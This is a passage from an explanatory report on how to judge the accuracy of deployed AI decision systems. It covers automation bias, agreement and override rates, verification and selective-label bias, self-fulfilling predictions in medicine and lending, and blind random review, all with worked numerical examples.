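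A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the labels, the software's output or the students' answers. Of the 25 knees that the archive labelled healthy, the panel judged six healthy, five diseased and 14 too uncertain to classify. On the 27 images it could classify, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the software, a gain that could be due to chance. Under the archive's labels, a student who accepted the software's "healthy" on a diseased knee could be marked correct because the archive had also mislabelled it.

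The experiment doesn't show how much of the original gain was false. A real gain is harder to confirm with only 27 images, and the panel members often disagreed before discussing them.

### When the system is better than its operators

Agreement rates can also make a system look worse than it is. If the system is 95% accurate and operators who are 80% accurate never defer to it, they agree with it in 77% of cases. Anyone who treats the operators' decisions as correct will conclude that the system errs in 23% of cases, when it errs in only 5%. In 19% of all cases, the system is right and the operator who disagrees with it is wrong. Even a perfect system would agree with these operators in only 80% of cases, because they are wrong in the other 20%.

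Agreement can fall further when a question has many possible answers, because two wrong answers need not match. In an invented example, a system gets 80% of diagnoses right and physicians working alone get 50% right. If their errors are independent and their wrong diagnoses never match, they will agree on only 40% of cases (0.80 × 0.50), and a hospital that judged the system by agreement would probably switch it off.

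Some mammography software outperforms its likely operators. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) had 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Biopsies or two years of follow-up established which women had cancer. The software distinguished cancers from healthy scans clearly better than junior residents did and slightly better than consultants, though the difference from consultants could be due to chance. The software was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents and 55% of its disagreements with consultants, so counting every disagreement as a software error would have been wrong more often than not.

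Shared errors had the opposite effect. The reported accuracy figures imply that junior residents and the software were both wrong in about 390 of 4,500 readings, when independent errors would have produced about 140. Some of the excess may have come from residents deferring to the software, since the counts best fit the round in which they saw its output. Agreement was 81%, not far below the software's implied accuracy of about 85%, but only because the two distortions largely cancelled out. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, a 2026 paper on imperfect reference standards, makes the general point that errors shared between a test and its reference can bias the test's apparent performance either way.

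### The radiologist's report as reference standard

Incorporation bias arises when a system's output enters the reference standard used to judge it, such as a radiologist's report. Suppose the software marks a harmless shadow as a bleed, and the radiologist accepts the finding and records it in the report. Anyone who later checks the software against the report will count the false alarm as a correct detection.

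Hospitals still have practical reasons for using radiologists' reports. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results as they work, and that later review by experts takes prohibitively long. The study assessed commercial software that detects bleeding in the brain, using language models to extract from each report whether the radiologist had found a bleed. It covered 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, far more than experts could have re-read.

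Using language models to read the reports introduced its own errors. When two of the researchers read 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones that conflicted with the software's result, they found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. The software's measured performance also depended on which language models did the reading. The same software results had a correlation of 0.52 with the reports when GPT-4o read them alone and 0.57 when nine models voted.

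But even a perfect reading of a report shows only what the radiologist wrote, and these radiologists could see the software's results while dictating. Flanders and colleagues acknowledge the resulting incorporation bias. They also describe an earlier study in which Rohren and colleagues re-examined the images from 200 randomly chosen scans on which similar software had found a bleed. Such a check can reveal false alarms that the radiologist had accepted, but not bleeds that the software and the radiologist both missed.

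### Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for American radiologists, has built a national monitoring service, the Assess-AI registry, on the same principle. Participating hospitals submit the software's results, the radiologists' reports and technical details of the scans. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry calculates how often they match the software's. ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) lists 12 uses that the registry covers, including brain bleeds, collapsed lungs and broken necks.

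The registry's data format does not record whether the radiologist saw the software's result before writing the report. ACR's *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (2024) requires the result, the software's name and version, and the date it ran. For the report, it requires the text, the date of the scan and an identifier for the physician. It has no field for when the result appeared on the radiologist's screen, whether the radiologist opened it or when the radiologist signed the report. The registry accepts only final reports, so it also lacks any draft the radiologist wrote before the result arrived.

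A hospital where radiologists read images before consulting the software can send the registry the same kind of record as one where they look at the software's marks first. Agreement between radiologists and the software is much better evidence of accuracy at the first hospital, but users of the registry can't tell which kind of hospital sent a record.

ACR calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" and warns that the language model that inferred them may make mistakes. That warning doesn't cover the software's influence on the radiologist. ACR's web page *Assess-AI* says the registry's reports assure hospitals that their algorithms are "performing as expected". A high rate of agreement can't support that assurance without some knowledge of how often radiologists defer to the software.

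Some vendors already record exposure. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, obtained such logs for software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at a large American hospital system. The logs record when the radiologist opened the scan, started a draft and signed the report, and whether they hovered over the software's key image. The typical radiologist received nearly all alerts after opening the scan, and hovered over the key image after about a third of them.

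A monitor could use these logs to separate drafts begun before an alert from drafts begun after it. But the logs can't show that a radiologist was unaware of the result, because the software displays a bright orange alert when it finds a clot, and a radiologist can see that alert without hovering over anything.

### Agreement over time

Trends in agreement are no easier to interpret. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a platform that tracks agreement alongside changes in a system's inputs and outputs. At each of two British hospital trusts, four readers reviewed 180 old chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. They saw the output of one of two commercial programs and had to accept or reject it as a whole.

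Agreement showed no trend at one trust. At the other it rose from roughly 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session, according to the fitted model (P = 0.02). Neither program changed during the study, so better software can't explain the rise. Either the readers changed or the later X-rays were easier to agree on. Nobody had established the right answers, and Luis and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish well-founded trust from automation bias.

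The readers at the trust where agreement rose were senior trainees who fitted the reviews around clinical work and on-call shifts, while those at the other trust were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside. This difference fits the evidence that workload and inexperience increase over-reliance, but eight readers are too few to settle whether they explain the rise. The platform also used a control chart to track each reader's running total of agreement above or below the expected rate. No reader's total crossed the limits that would have signalled a lasting change, although one drifted towards the upper limit and another drifted down.

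Two details limit what a hospital could learn from such a platform. Readers could accept an output only if they agreed with every finding in it, so a program that lists more findings will be rejected more often. A reader who agrees with each finding 97% of the time would accept 91% of outputs with three findings and 74% of those with ten. The platform also kept its raw data for only 30 days. The researchers missed that deadline at the trust where agreement rose, so they could not check whether the inputs or outputs had also changed. At least one author is affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

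The pulmonary embolism study shows a larger change in live use. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year after it arrived, and about 12% by the second year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the software was usually right, or may have stopped checking it as carefully. Pressure to avoid liability for a missed clot could also have contributed.

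If the software went on flagging about 11% of scans, that drop in rejections should have raised the share of all scans with a diagnosis by about 2 percentage points, or nearly a fifth. That share rose only from 10.1% before the software to 10.3% afterwards. Perhaps the software's flags improved, or radiologists became less willing to diagnose clots that it had not flagged. Monthly rates varied between 7% and 14%, so a temporary rise could also have gone unnoticed.

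Overall agreement can hide all of this. Radiologists and the software agreed on 96.7% of scans, but the radiologists found no clot in about 90% of scans, so software that never flagged anything would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. Monitors should therefore report agreement separately for positive and negative outputs, particularly when the condition is rare.

### Overrides

The override rate is the share of cases in which the operator departs from the output, or 1 − A. It has the same weaknesses as agreement, but monitors often read it as a count of the system's mistakes. An override may mean that the system was wrong, that the operator was wrong, or that the two applied different thresholds to a borderline case. The operator may also have had information that the system lacked.

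Overrides become weaker evidence of error as the system improves. In the model, if operators are 90% accurate and the system is 80% accurate, 69% of overrides are correct. If the system is 95% accurate instead, 32% are. The deference rate changes the number of overrides but not the share that are correct.

Two groups of operators can have the same override rate for opposite reasons. In the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists who hovered over about 8% of alerts and those who hovered over about 45% both rejected 19% of positive findings, while those in between rejected 9%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group largely bypassed the software while the second examined its findings closely. A manager who saw only the 19% could not tell which radiologists needed to pay more attention.

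Rates for individual operators are also very noisy. Some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive findings in a year and others rejected almost none, but some of this difference is probably luck. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, which works out at about seven positive findings a year. If every such radiologist had the same underlying rejection rate of 16%, about 30% of them would reject none of their seven by chance, and about 9% would reject three or more.

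Targets for override rates would make the record worse. If a department asks staff to explain every override but not every agreement, the override rate may fall just because agreeing is quicker. If it expects a minimum number of overrides as proof of vigilance, staff can reach that number by overriding the system in cases where doing so hardly matters.

### Complaints and incident reports

People can only report problems they notice, and some errors are much easier to notice than others. A claimant whose advance DWP wrongly refuses knows at once that something has gone wrong, although not necessarily that a model was involved. A fraudster whose request goes through has no reason to complain, and a patient with a missed tumour has none either, at least until symptoms appear. Complaints therefore provide more information about wrongful refusals than about missed fraud, and more about false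 alarms than about missed disease.

Reports from staff depend on the same vigilance that automation bias weakens. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors a year, operators notice 30% of them, and they report a tenth of those they notice. The department receives 30 reports. If errors double to 2,000 but operators notice only 15% of them, the department still receives 30. A new form that makes reporting easier can also raise the number of reports.

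Luis and colleagues describe user feedback, occasional audits and adverse-event reports as inconsistent and poor at revealing gradual decline. Yet these methods remain a large part of official monitoring. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical AI after launch is limited to measures such as adverse-event reports and required studies, and that radiology departments have no obligation to monitor performance continuously.

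A single report can still be valuable because it gives someone a case to investigate. One claimant's complaint may reveal that a form has started sending zeros in place of blank fields, a fault that affects thousands of other claimants. The absence of complaints is much weaker evidence that the system works than a complaint is that something is wrong.

### Sudden changes and differences between sites

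Agreement and override rates are most useful for detecting large, abrupt faults. Operators' skill and habits rarely change overnight, so a jump in overrides on the day of a software update is probably related to the update. Suppose operators handle 500 cases a week, defer to the system in 70% of them, and judge the rest with 90% accuracy. If the system is 80% accurate, they override it about 39 times a week. If a fault cuts its accuracy to 50%, no better than chance, overrides rise to about 75, far outside the usual weekly variation. If accuracy slips to 70%, overrides rise to only 51, and growing deference could easily hide a slow slip over a year.

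Comparisons between sites can reveal local faults. ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes a chart that compares a hospital's rate of agreement for an algorithm with the national rate. A hospital well below the national rate may have an unusual scanner or a faulty connection, and the registry's technical data can help to find the cause. Its radiologists may equally be checking the software more carefully than those elsewhere. A hospital well above the national rate is also worth investigating, because its radiologists may have stopped checking. If an update damages the software everywhere at once, the national rate moves too, so no hospital stands out.

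An unexplained change in the override rate is a reason to review cases, and organisations can decide in advance how large a change should prompt a review. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for ultrasound staff, recommends auditing override patterns periodically and defining in advance which events require a department to reassess or suspend a tool.

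ACR's tools help hospitals trace cases where the operator and the system disagree. This is useful for finding the cause of a sudden change, but it is a poor way to count errors. If a system is 80% accurate, and its operators defer to it in 70% of cases and are 90% accurate in the rest, only 27% of the system's errors lead to a disagreement. The operators agree with the other 73%, so a monitor also has to sample cases where they agreed, preferably for review by someone who has not seen the system's output.

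## How acting on a prediction hides whether it was right

An operator who acts on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome, cause it or leave it unknown. This makes it harder to check predictions against real outcomes, even when those outcomes can be recorded without relying on the operator's opinion. A bank can check whether a borrower repays, and a hospital can count the patients who come back within a month, but these results often depend on what the loan officer or doctor did about the prediction.

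### Cases that nobody checks

In the invented example of 10,000 requests for a benefit advance, 200 were fraudulent and the model flagged 100 of those. If the department investigated only flagged requests, it would find only those 100 frauds and calculate a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 50%. This error in measured accuracy is called verification bias, and it arises because the system's output determines which cases get checked.

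Medical statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1983, when Begg and Greenes analysed it and proposed a correction that researchers have used widely since. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary cancer screening programme in which most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy and few of the others do.

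| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan was abnormal in 50 of the 55 with cancer, a sensitivity of 91%, and normal in 35 of the 60 without it, a specificity of 58%. The correction assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result. Under that assumption, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer. Sensitivity then falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%.

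De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the correction works only if nothing except the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, cancer is probably rarer among the other 360, and the correction will overstate the number of missed cancers. Later methods can adjust for recorded symptoms, but the same data can't show whether anything unrecorded also influenced the doctors.

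Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on a few patients. Each of the five cancers found after a normal scan represents ten in the whole group. If the biopsies had found only two, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test, and found that its corrected estimate of accuracy was about as precise as that of a study of 100 people who all had the test. They also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. If the test had missed one case among the participants who had the definitive examination, the corrected sensitivity would have been 70%.

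Checking unflagged cases less thoroughly than flagged ones causes a related problem. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple physical test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were due an X-ray, while those who passed were due a phone call about a week later. Some patients who passed had an X-ray anyway, and estimates from those X-rays put the test's negative predictive value (the share of patients passing the test who have no fracture) below the 97% that doctors wanted. A benefits office has a similar problem if it investigates flagged claims but assumes that every other claim is legitimate unless someone reports it.

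Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors had not recognised.

### Applicants who never get the chance

A biopsy could show whether an unchecked patient has cancer, but when a bank refuses a loan, there will never be a repayment record to check. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem and illustrated it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

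Unlike fraud screening, which hides a system's misses, lending hides its false alarms. When a bank refuses the applicants its system marks as risky, it doesn't find out how many would have repaid. Its records show every borrower who defaulted after a favourable score, so the bank can count the mistakes that lost it money but not those that wrongly denied applicants a loan.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to compare a new algorithm with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right. But it had no repayment records for loans that the officers had refused and the algorithm would have approved, so it could not tell who was right about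 those.

The company can still calculate the lowest and highest default rates the algorithm could have had. Suppose the algorithm would approve 650 applicants. Officers approved 500 of them, of whom 40 defaulted, and refused the other 150. The algorithm's default rate would be 6% (40 of 650) if all 150 would have repaid, and 29% (190 of 650) if all would have defaulted. This range widens as the algorithm approves more people whom officers refused, so the record is least useful for judging an algorithm that would change lending most.

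Lenders usually want a single figure, and can get one by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with similar records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for this. Among people with the same recorded details, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and people of every kind must have had some chance of approval. The first condition fails if an officer refused someone because of an evasive interview answer that nobody wrote down. The second fails if the bank automatically refuses everyone below a certain score, because no approved applicant has a score that low. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), which covers credit and pretrial release, drops the first condition and calculates a range instead of a single figure.

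### When the intervention works

A system can look inaccurate because staff used its predictions to prevent the outcomes it predicted. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will have an unplanned readmission to hospital within 30 days. A clinician who sees the prediction can schedule a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one.

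Suppose that clinicians follow up 80% of flagged patients, that 40% of flagged patients would be readmitted without follow-up, and that follow-up halves the risk. Of every 100 flagged patients, 80 get follow-up, and 16 of them are readmitted. Of the 20 who don't, 8 are readmitted. The hospital counts 24 readmissions and reports a positive predictive value of 24%. Under that measure, the other 76 flags count as false alarms, although 16 of those patients avoided readmission because clinicians acted on the flag.

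If clinicians choose whom to follow up regardless of risk, the measured PPV is

p × (1 − t × e)

where p is the share of flagged patients who would return without follow-up, t is the share who get follow-up, and e is the proportion by which follow-up cuts their risk.

| Would return without follow-up (p) | Get follow-up (t) | Cut in risk (e) | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
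| 40% | 80% | 50% | 24% |
| 40% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 50% | 24% |
| 24% | 80% | 0% | 24% |
| 40% | 80% | 0% | 40% |

A measured PPV of 24% could therefore come from a good model and effective follow-up, a weaker model and less follow-up, or a much weaker model and useless appointments. Changes in PPV over time are just as ambiguous. If clinicians come to trust the model and follow up everyone it flags, its measured PPV falls from 24% to 20%. If the appointments stop doing any good, the measured PPV rises to 40%, and a hospital that tracks only PPV will think its model has improved.

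Feng and colleagues point out that the negative predictive value tends to be too high. This can happen, for example, when clinicians follow up with some unflagged patients who look unwell. If the follow-up appointment prevents a readmission, a case the model missed is recorded as a correct prediction.

One name for this problem is "interfering medical interventions". In any field, an interfering intervention is an action that someone takes because of a prediction and that changes the predicted outcome. Performativity is the broader term for a prediction's influence on the data used to judge it. It affects forecasts more than diagnoses. Recalling a patient can't change whether a tumour was present on the mammogram when the software read it, but a readmission is still in the future when a model predicts it, so acting on the prediction can prevent it.

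### When the prediction brings about the outcome

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performativity, contrasts the readmission model with models that predict death. Predicting a high risk of readmission prompts extra care, which makes the prediction less likely to come true, whereas predicting a high risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, which makes death more likely.

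Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to die, and half of them would die even with full treatment. Doctors withhold treatment from 90, who all die, and treat the other 10, of whom five die. The model appears 95% correct because 95 patients die, but 45 of them would have lived with treatment. An evaluator who looks only at the deaths can't distinguish this model from one that had found patients whom no treatment could save.

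Predictions can also be self-fulfilling without anyone withholding anything. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a poor credit score, which makes the loan harder to repay. Feng and colleagues note that an emergency department may be more willing to readmit a patient whom the model had earlier labelled high-risk. The label then affects the recorded outcome even if the patient's health is the same.

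van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival for six months from how fast the tumour is growing, and from then on treats only patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

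Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 survive without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive either way. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours, so 20 more patients die within six months. Survival also becomes easier to predict, because the gap between the groups widens from 40 against 60 survivors to 20 against 60. As a result, the model scores better on the AUC, the usual measure of how well a model separates two outcomes. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half, and it rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

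A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If a hospital uses the model to start treating high-risk patients who previously got nothing, successful treatment brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's, which lowers the AUC. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would lose a model that worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means for each combination of old and new treatment policy.

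| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | High-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

These results hold in a simple setting, with two kinds of patient in fixed proportions and an old policy that treated all of them or none. Real hospitals' old policies usually treated some patients and not others, and drift can also change their AUC, so they can't infer harm or benefit directly from the table. The results do show that a hospital can't interpret a change in AUC without knowing how treatment changed. In simulations where treatment helped on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1,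 and harm could occur even when the effect of treatment did not differ greatly between the two groups.

They also examined calibration. A model is well calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts, so that 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. In the same simple setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after launch can't have improved treatment decisions. Either it didn't change who got treatment, or it changed treatment only for patients on whom treatment had no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model would have predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% would have survived. Poor calibration would have alerted the hospital to a change, but a better treatment policy would also have made the predictions less well calibrated.

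Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that hospitals should track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes rather than predictive accuracy alone. A rise in deaths after launch is a reason to look closer, although something other than the system may have caused it, such as a new policy introduced the same month.

### Retraining on the altered record

Developers often respond to a fall in accuracy by retraining the model on recent data. This is sensible if the fall came from drift, but if it came from operators acting on the predictions, retraining biases the new model. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a score showing that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors see the score and take patients off the drug, so fewer patients are admitted. A new score based on patients' original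 prescriptions and their later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger.

The original model estimated the risk to patients when no score was in use. Its replacement estimates the risk to patients whose doctors acted on the original score. Once the hospital swaps the models, doctors stop acting on the original score, so the replacement's estimates describe conditions that no longer exist.

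Repeated retraining can make predictions swing back and forth. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of readmission, follow-up halves it, and the hospital follows up with anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so these patients get follow-up and 20% return. The second model learns from that record and predicts 20%, so they get no follow-up and 40% return. The third predicts 40% again. Each model fits its training data, but half of them leave high-risk patients without follow-up.

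If staff respond more gradually, the predictions settle. For example, if the share of patients who get follow-up always equals the predicted risk, successive models would predict 40%, 32%, 33.6% and so on, approaching 33.3%. At that point the model correctly predicts what happens after clinicians have acted on its prediction. Liley and colleagues prove that both patterns can occur under general conditions, and that a stable prediction does not necessarily lead to the fewest bad outcomes. A clinician who reads 33.3% as the risk without follow-up will also underestimate how much follow-up reduces risk.

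Their proofs assume that each model learns only from the latest data and that patients are otherwise alike from one round to the next. Developers who keep older data can do better, but they still have to work out whether an old model became inaccurate because the world changed or because people acted on it. One solution is to handle a randomly chosen hold-out group of cases without the system's output. Ordinary retraining is safe if nobody acts on the score.

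Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated these effects using records of 130,000 critical care admissions at two American institutions. *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (Belli, 2023) reports that they looked at retraining a model after use, building a new model after another had been in use, and running two models at once. Acting on predictions could make the models perform worse. Two models can interfere with each other because treatment prompted by one changes outcomes that the other predicts. For example, a warning of infection that leads to earlier antibiotics may prevent deaths that a separate model had forecast.

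Missing outcomes bias retraining as well. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulates a problem found at child-welfare hotlines, where the outcome of a report is known only if a worker investigates it. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse when trained only on investigated cases. A model trained only to imitate the workers' decisions was unaffected, because every report has a decision, but such a model also copies the workers' mistakes.

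### Deference removes the comparison

A hospital can try to recover the true PPV by looking at flagged patients who got no treatment. In the readmission example, 40% of these patients return, so the true PPV is 40%. The hospital can no longer use this method if clinicians come to treat every flagged patient.

Suppose the model flags 500 patients a year. If clinicians follow up 80% of them, 100 get no follow-up, and if 40 of those return, the 95% confidence interval for the true positive predictive value runs from about 30% to 50%. If clinicians follow up 98%, only 10 get no follow-up. If 4 of those return, the interval runs from about 12% to 74%, which is too wide to tell a good model from a poor one.

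The few untreated patients are also less likely to be typical. When clinicians act on nearly every flag, the exceptions may be patients who declined an appointment or who seemed obviously well. Statistical corrections can allow for such differences if the reasons are recorded, and the control charts that Feng and colleagues study include these corrections. To estimate average PPV, the corrections require positivity, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. Positivity weakens when clinicians usually defer to the system, so automation bias makes both the outcome record and the record of operators' opinions less informative.

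### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

An organisation may not know whether its predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test for this, called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, which the organisation can run before launch, while it is still collecting training data.

To find out whether predictions change outcomes, the test assigns a positive or negative prediction to each case at random and passes it on as though it were real. After the outcomes are known, a standard statistical test compares the two groups. Because the predictions were random, a difference too large to be luck means that they changed the outcomes. Comparing people the model flagged with those it didn't would not show this. The model selects people at higher risk, so flagged patients should return to hospital more often even if nobody reads the flags.

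Gower-Winter and Krempl also estimate how many cases the test needs. If a share a of people have the outcome after a negative prediction and a share b after a positive one, the number needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

at the usual 5% significance level. If 20% of patients return after a negative prediction and 12% after a positive one, the formula gives 162 patients per group. But with that number the test would detect the difference only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a hospital would need about 330 per group. Small effects need far more cases. If the figures were 20% and 19%, even the formula's minimum would be about 12,000 per group.

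Real data for trying out the test were hard to find. Gower-Winter and Krempl used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (P = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (P = 0.87). The effect in the men's data was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The exercise shows that the calculation works on real records, but an item's position on a web page is not much like a risk score used by a doctor.

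Predictions can affect outcomes even when the test finds no effect. If a flag helps one group of patients and harms another equally, the average outcomes may not differ. Outcomes that take years to appear also delay the result, and errors in recording them can make it wrong. A positive result shows that outcomes depend on the predictions, so an organisation can't treat those outcomes as an independent standard for checking the predictions, but it doesn't measure how accurate any particular model is.

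The main obstacle in high-stakes work is ethical. Random predictions would mean telling doctors that some very sick patients are at low risk, and telling caseworkers that honest claimants look fraudulent. Operators might also start to ignore the predictions if they noticed that many were absurd, and the test would then understate the influence of a model they trusted. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be inappropriate to use a machine learning model at all where the effects are too subtle to detect with an acceptable number of random predictions and no other method can detect them.

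## Blind review of randomly sampled cases

An organisation can measure a system's accuracy without relying on its operators by having other people judge a random sample of cases, both flagged and unflagged. Random sampling prevents the system's output from determining which cases get checked. The reviewers don't see that output, so it can't sway their judgement.

The method suits facts that reviewers can still check later, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a claimant understated their income. It works less well for forecasts. For example, once a patient has had a follow-up appointment, no reviewer can tell from the file whether they would have come back to hospital without it.

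### From sample to estimate

The organisation starts by dividing its cases into flagged and unflagged and drawing a random sample from each group at a known rate. This stratified sampling helps because flags tend to be rare. If a system flags 5% of cases, a plain random sample of 600 would include only about 30 flagged ones, too few to estimate the positive predictive value (PPV) precisely.

Someone outside the review team then removes the system's output from the files and shuffles the two groups together. Even without the score, a reviewer could infer the flag from the operator's decision, a mark on the image or a letter asking the claimant for extra documents, so these have to be removed too.

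The reviewers should be at least as well qualified as the operators. They also need an exact question, because "Did this claimant commit fraud?" and "Did this request deserve a closer look?" can have different answers. Ideally, two reviewers judge each case separately, and a third, who also has not seen the output, settles disagreements.

The last step is to weight the results so that they represent the whole caseload. In this invented example, a system has handled 10,000 cases and flagged 500.

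| | Cases | Reviewed | Found positive | Cases each review represents | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 120 | 2.5 | 300 |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 400 | 8 | 23.75 | 190 |

PPV is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The system missed an estimated 190 positive cases, so its sensitivity is 300 out of 490, or about 61%. In general,

sensitivity = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of each that reviewers find positive. Without the weights, the organisation would see that 120 of the 128 positives in its sample had a flag and report a sensitivity of 94%.

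Begg and Greenes's correction for verification bias uses the same arithmetic, but here random sampling makes its assumption about unchecked cases true on average.

### Why rare misses need large samples

The estimate of 190 missed cases is based on eight files. The 95% confidence interval for the share of positives among unflagged cases is about 1.0% to 3.9%, or 97 to 370 missed cases. If the PPV is exactly 60%, sensitivity could be anywhere from 45% to 76%. The PPV estimate is much more precise, with an interval of about 53% to 67%, even though it comes from half as many reviews.

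Reviewing four times as many unflagged cases roughly halves the uncertainty. If reviewers found 32 positives in 1,600, the interval would run from 1.4% to 2.8%, and sensitivity would lie between about 53% and 69%. Rarer misses are harder to measure. If only 2 in every 1,000 unflagged cases were positive, a sample of 400 would contain none 45% of the time. Even if reviewers found none in 400, a rate of up to about 0.75% would still be plausible, or about 71 missed cases in 9,500.

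If the system scores each case, an organisation can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. For example, if 130 of the 190 misses are among the 1,000 cases just below the threshold, reviewing 200 of those and 200 of the other 8,500 would cut the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) from about 67 missed cases to 56. The sample should still include some of the lowest-scoring cases, because a fault that turns blank fields into zeros could give a fraudulent request a very low score.

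### When reviewers are wrong or disagree

Blind reviewers make mistakes too, and even a low error rate matters when true misses are rare. If reviewers recognise 90% of positive cases and wrongly call 1% of negative ones positive, about four of the eight positives they found among the unflagged cases would be mistakes. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers the estimated number of missed cases from 190 to about 107 and raises the system's estimated sensitivity from 61% to 76%.

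This is the main reason for having a second reviewer. If two people each wrongly call 1% of negative cases positive, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong about only one negative case in 10,000. In practice, they will tend to misjudge the same ambiguous files, so the gain is smaller. Reviewers who keep finding positives may also become more willing to call a borderline case positive, and in the example 21% of the sample is positive, compared with only about 5% of the caseload.

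Some cases have no clear answer. The panel that regraded 50 knee X-rays for Baltay and colleagues could not classify 23 of them. Leaving such cases out can bias the result if the system also makes more errors on them, so reporting a range is safer. If reviewers were unsure about four more of the 400 unflagged cases, and all four were positive, the estimate of missed cases would rise from 190 to 285 and sensitivity would fall to 51%.

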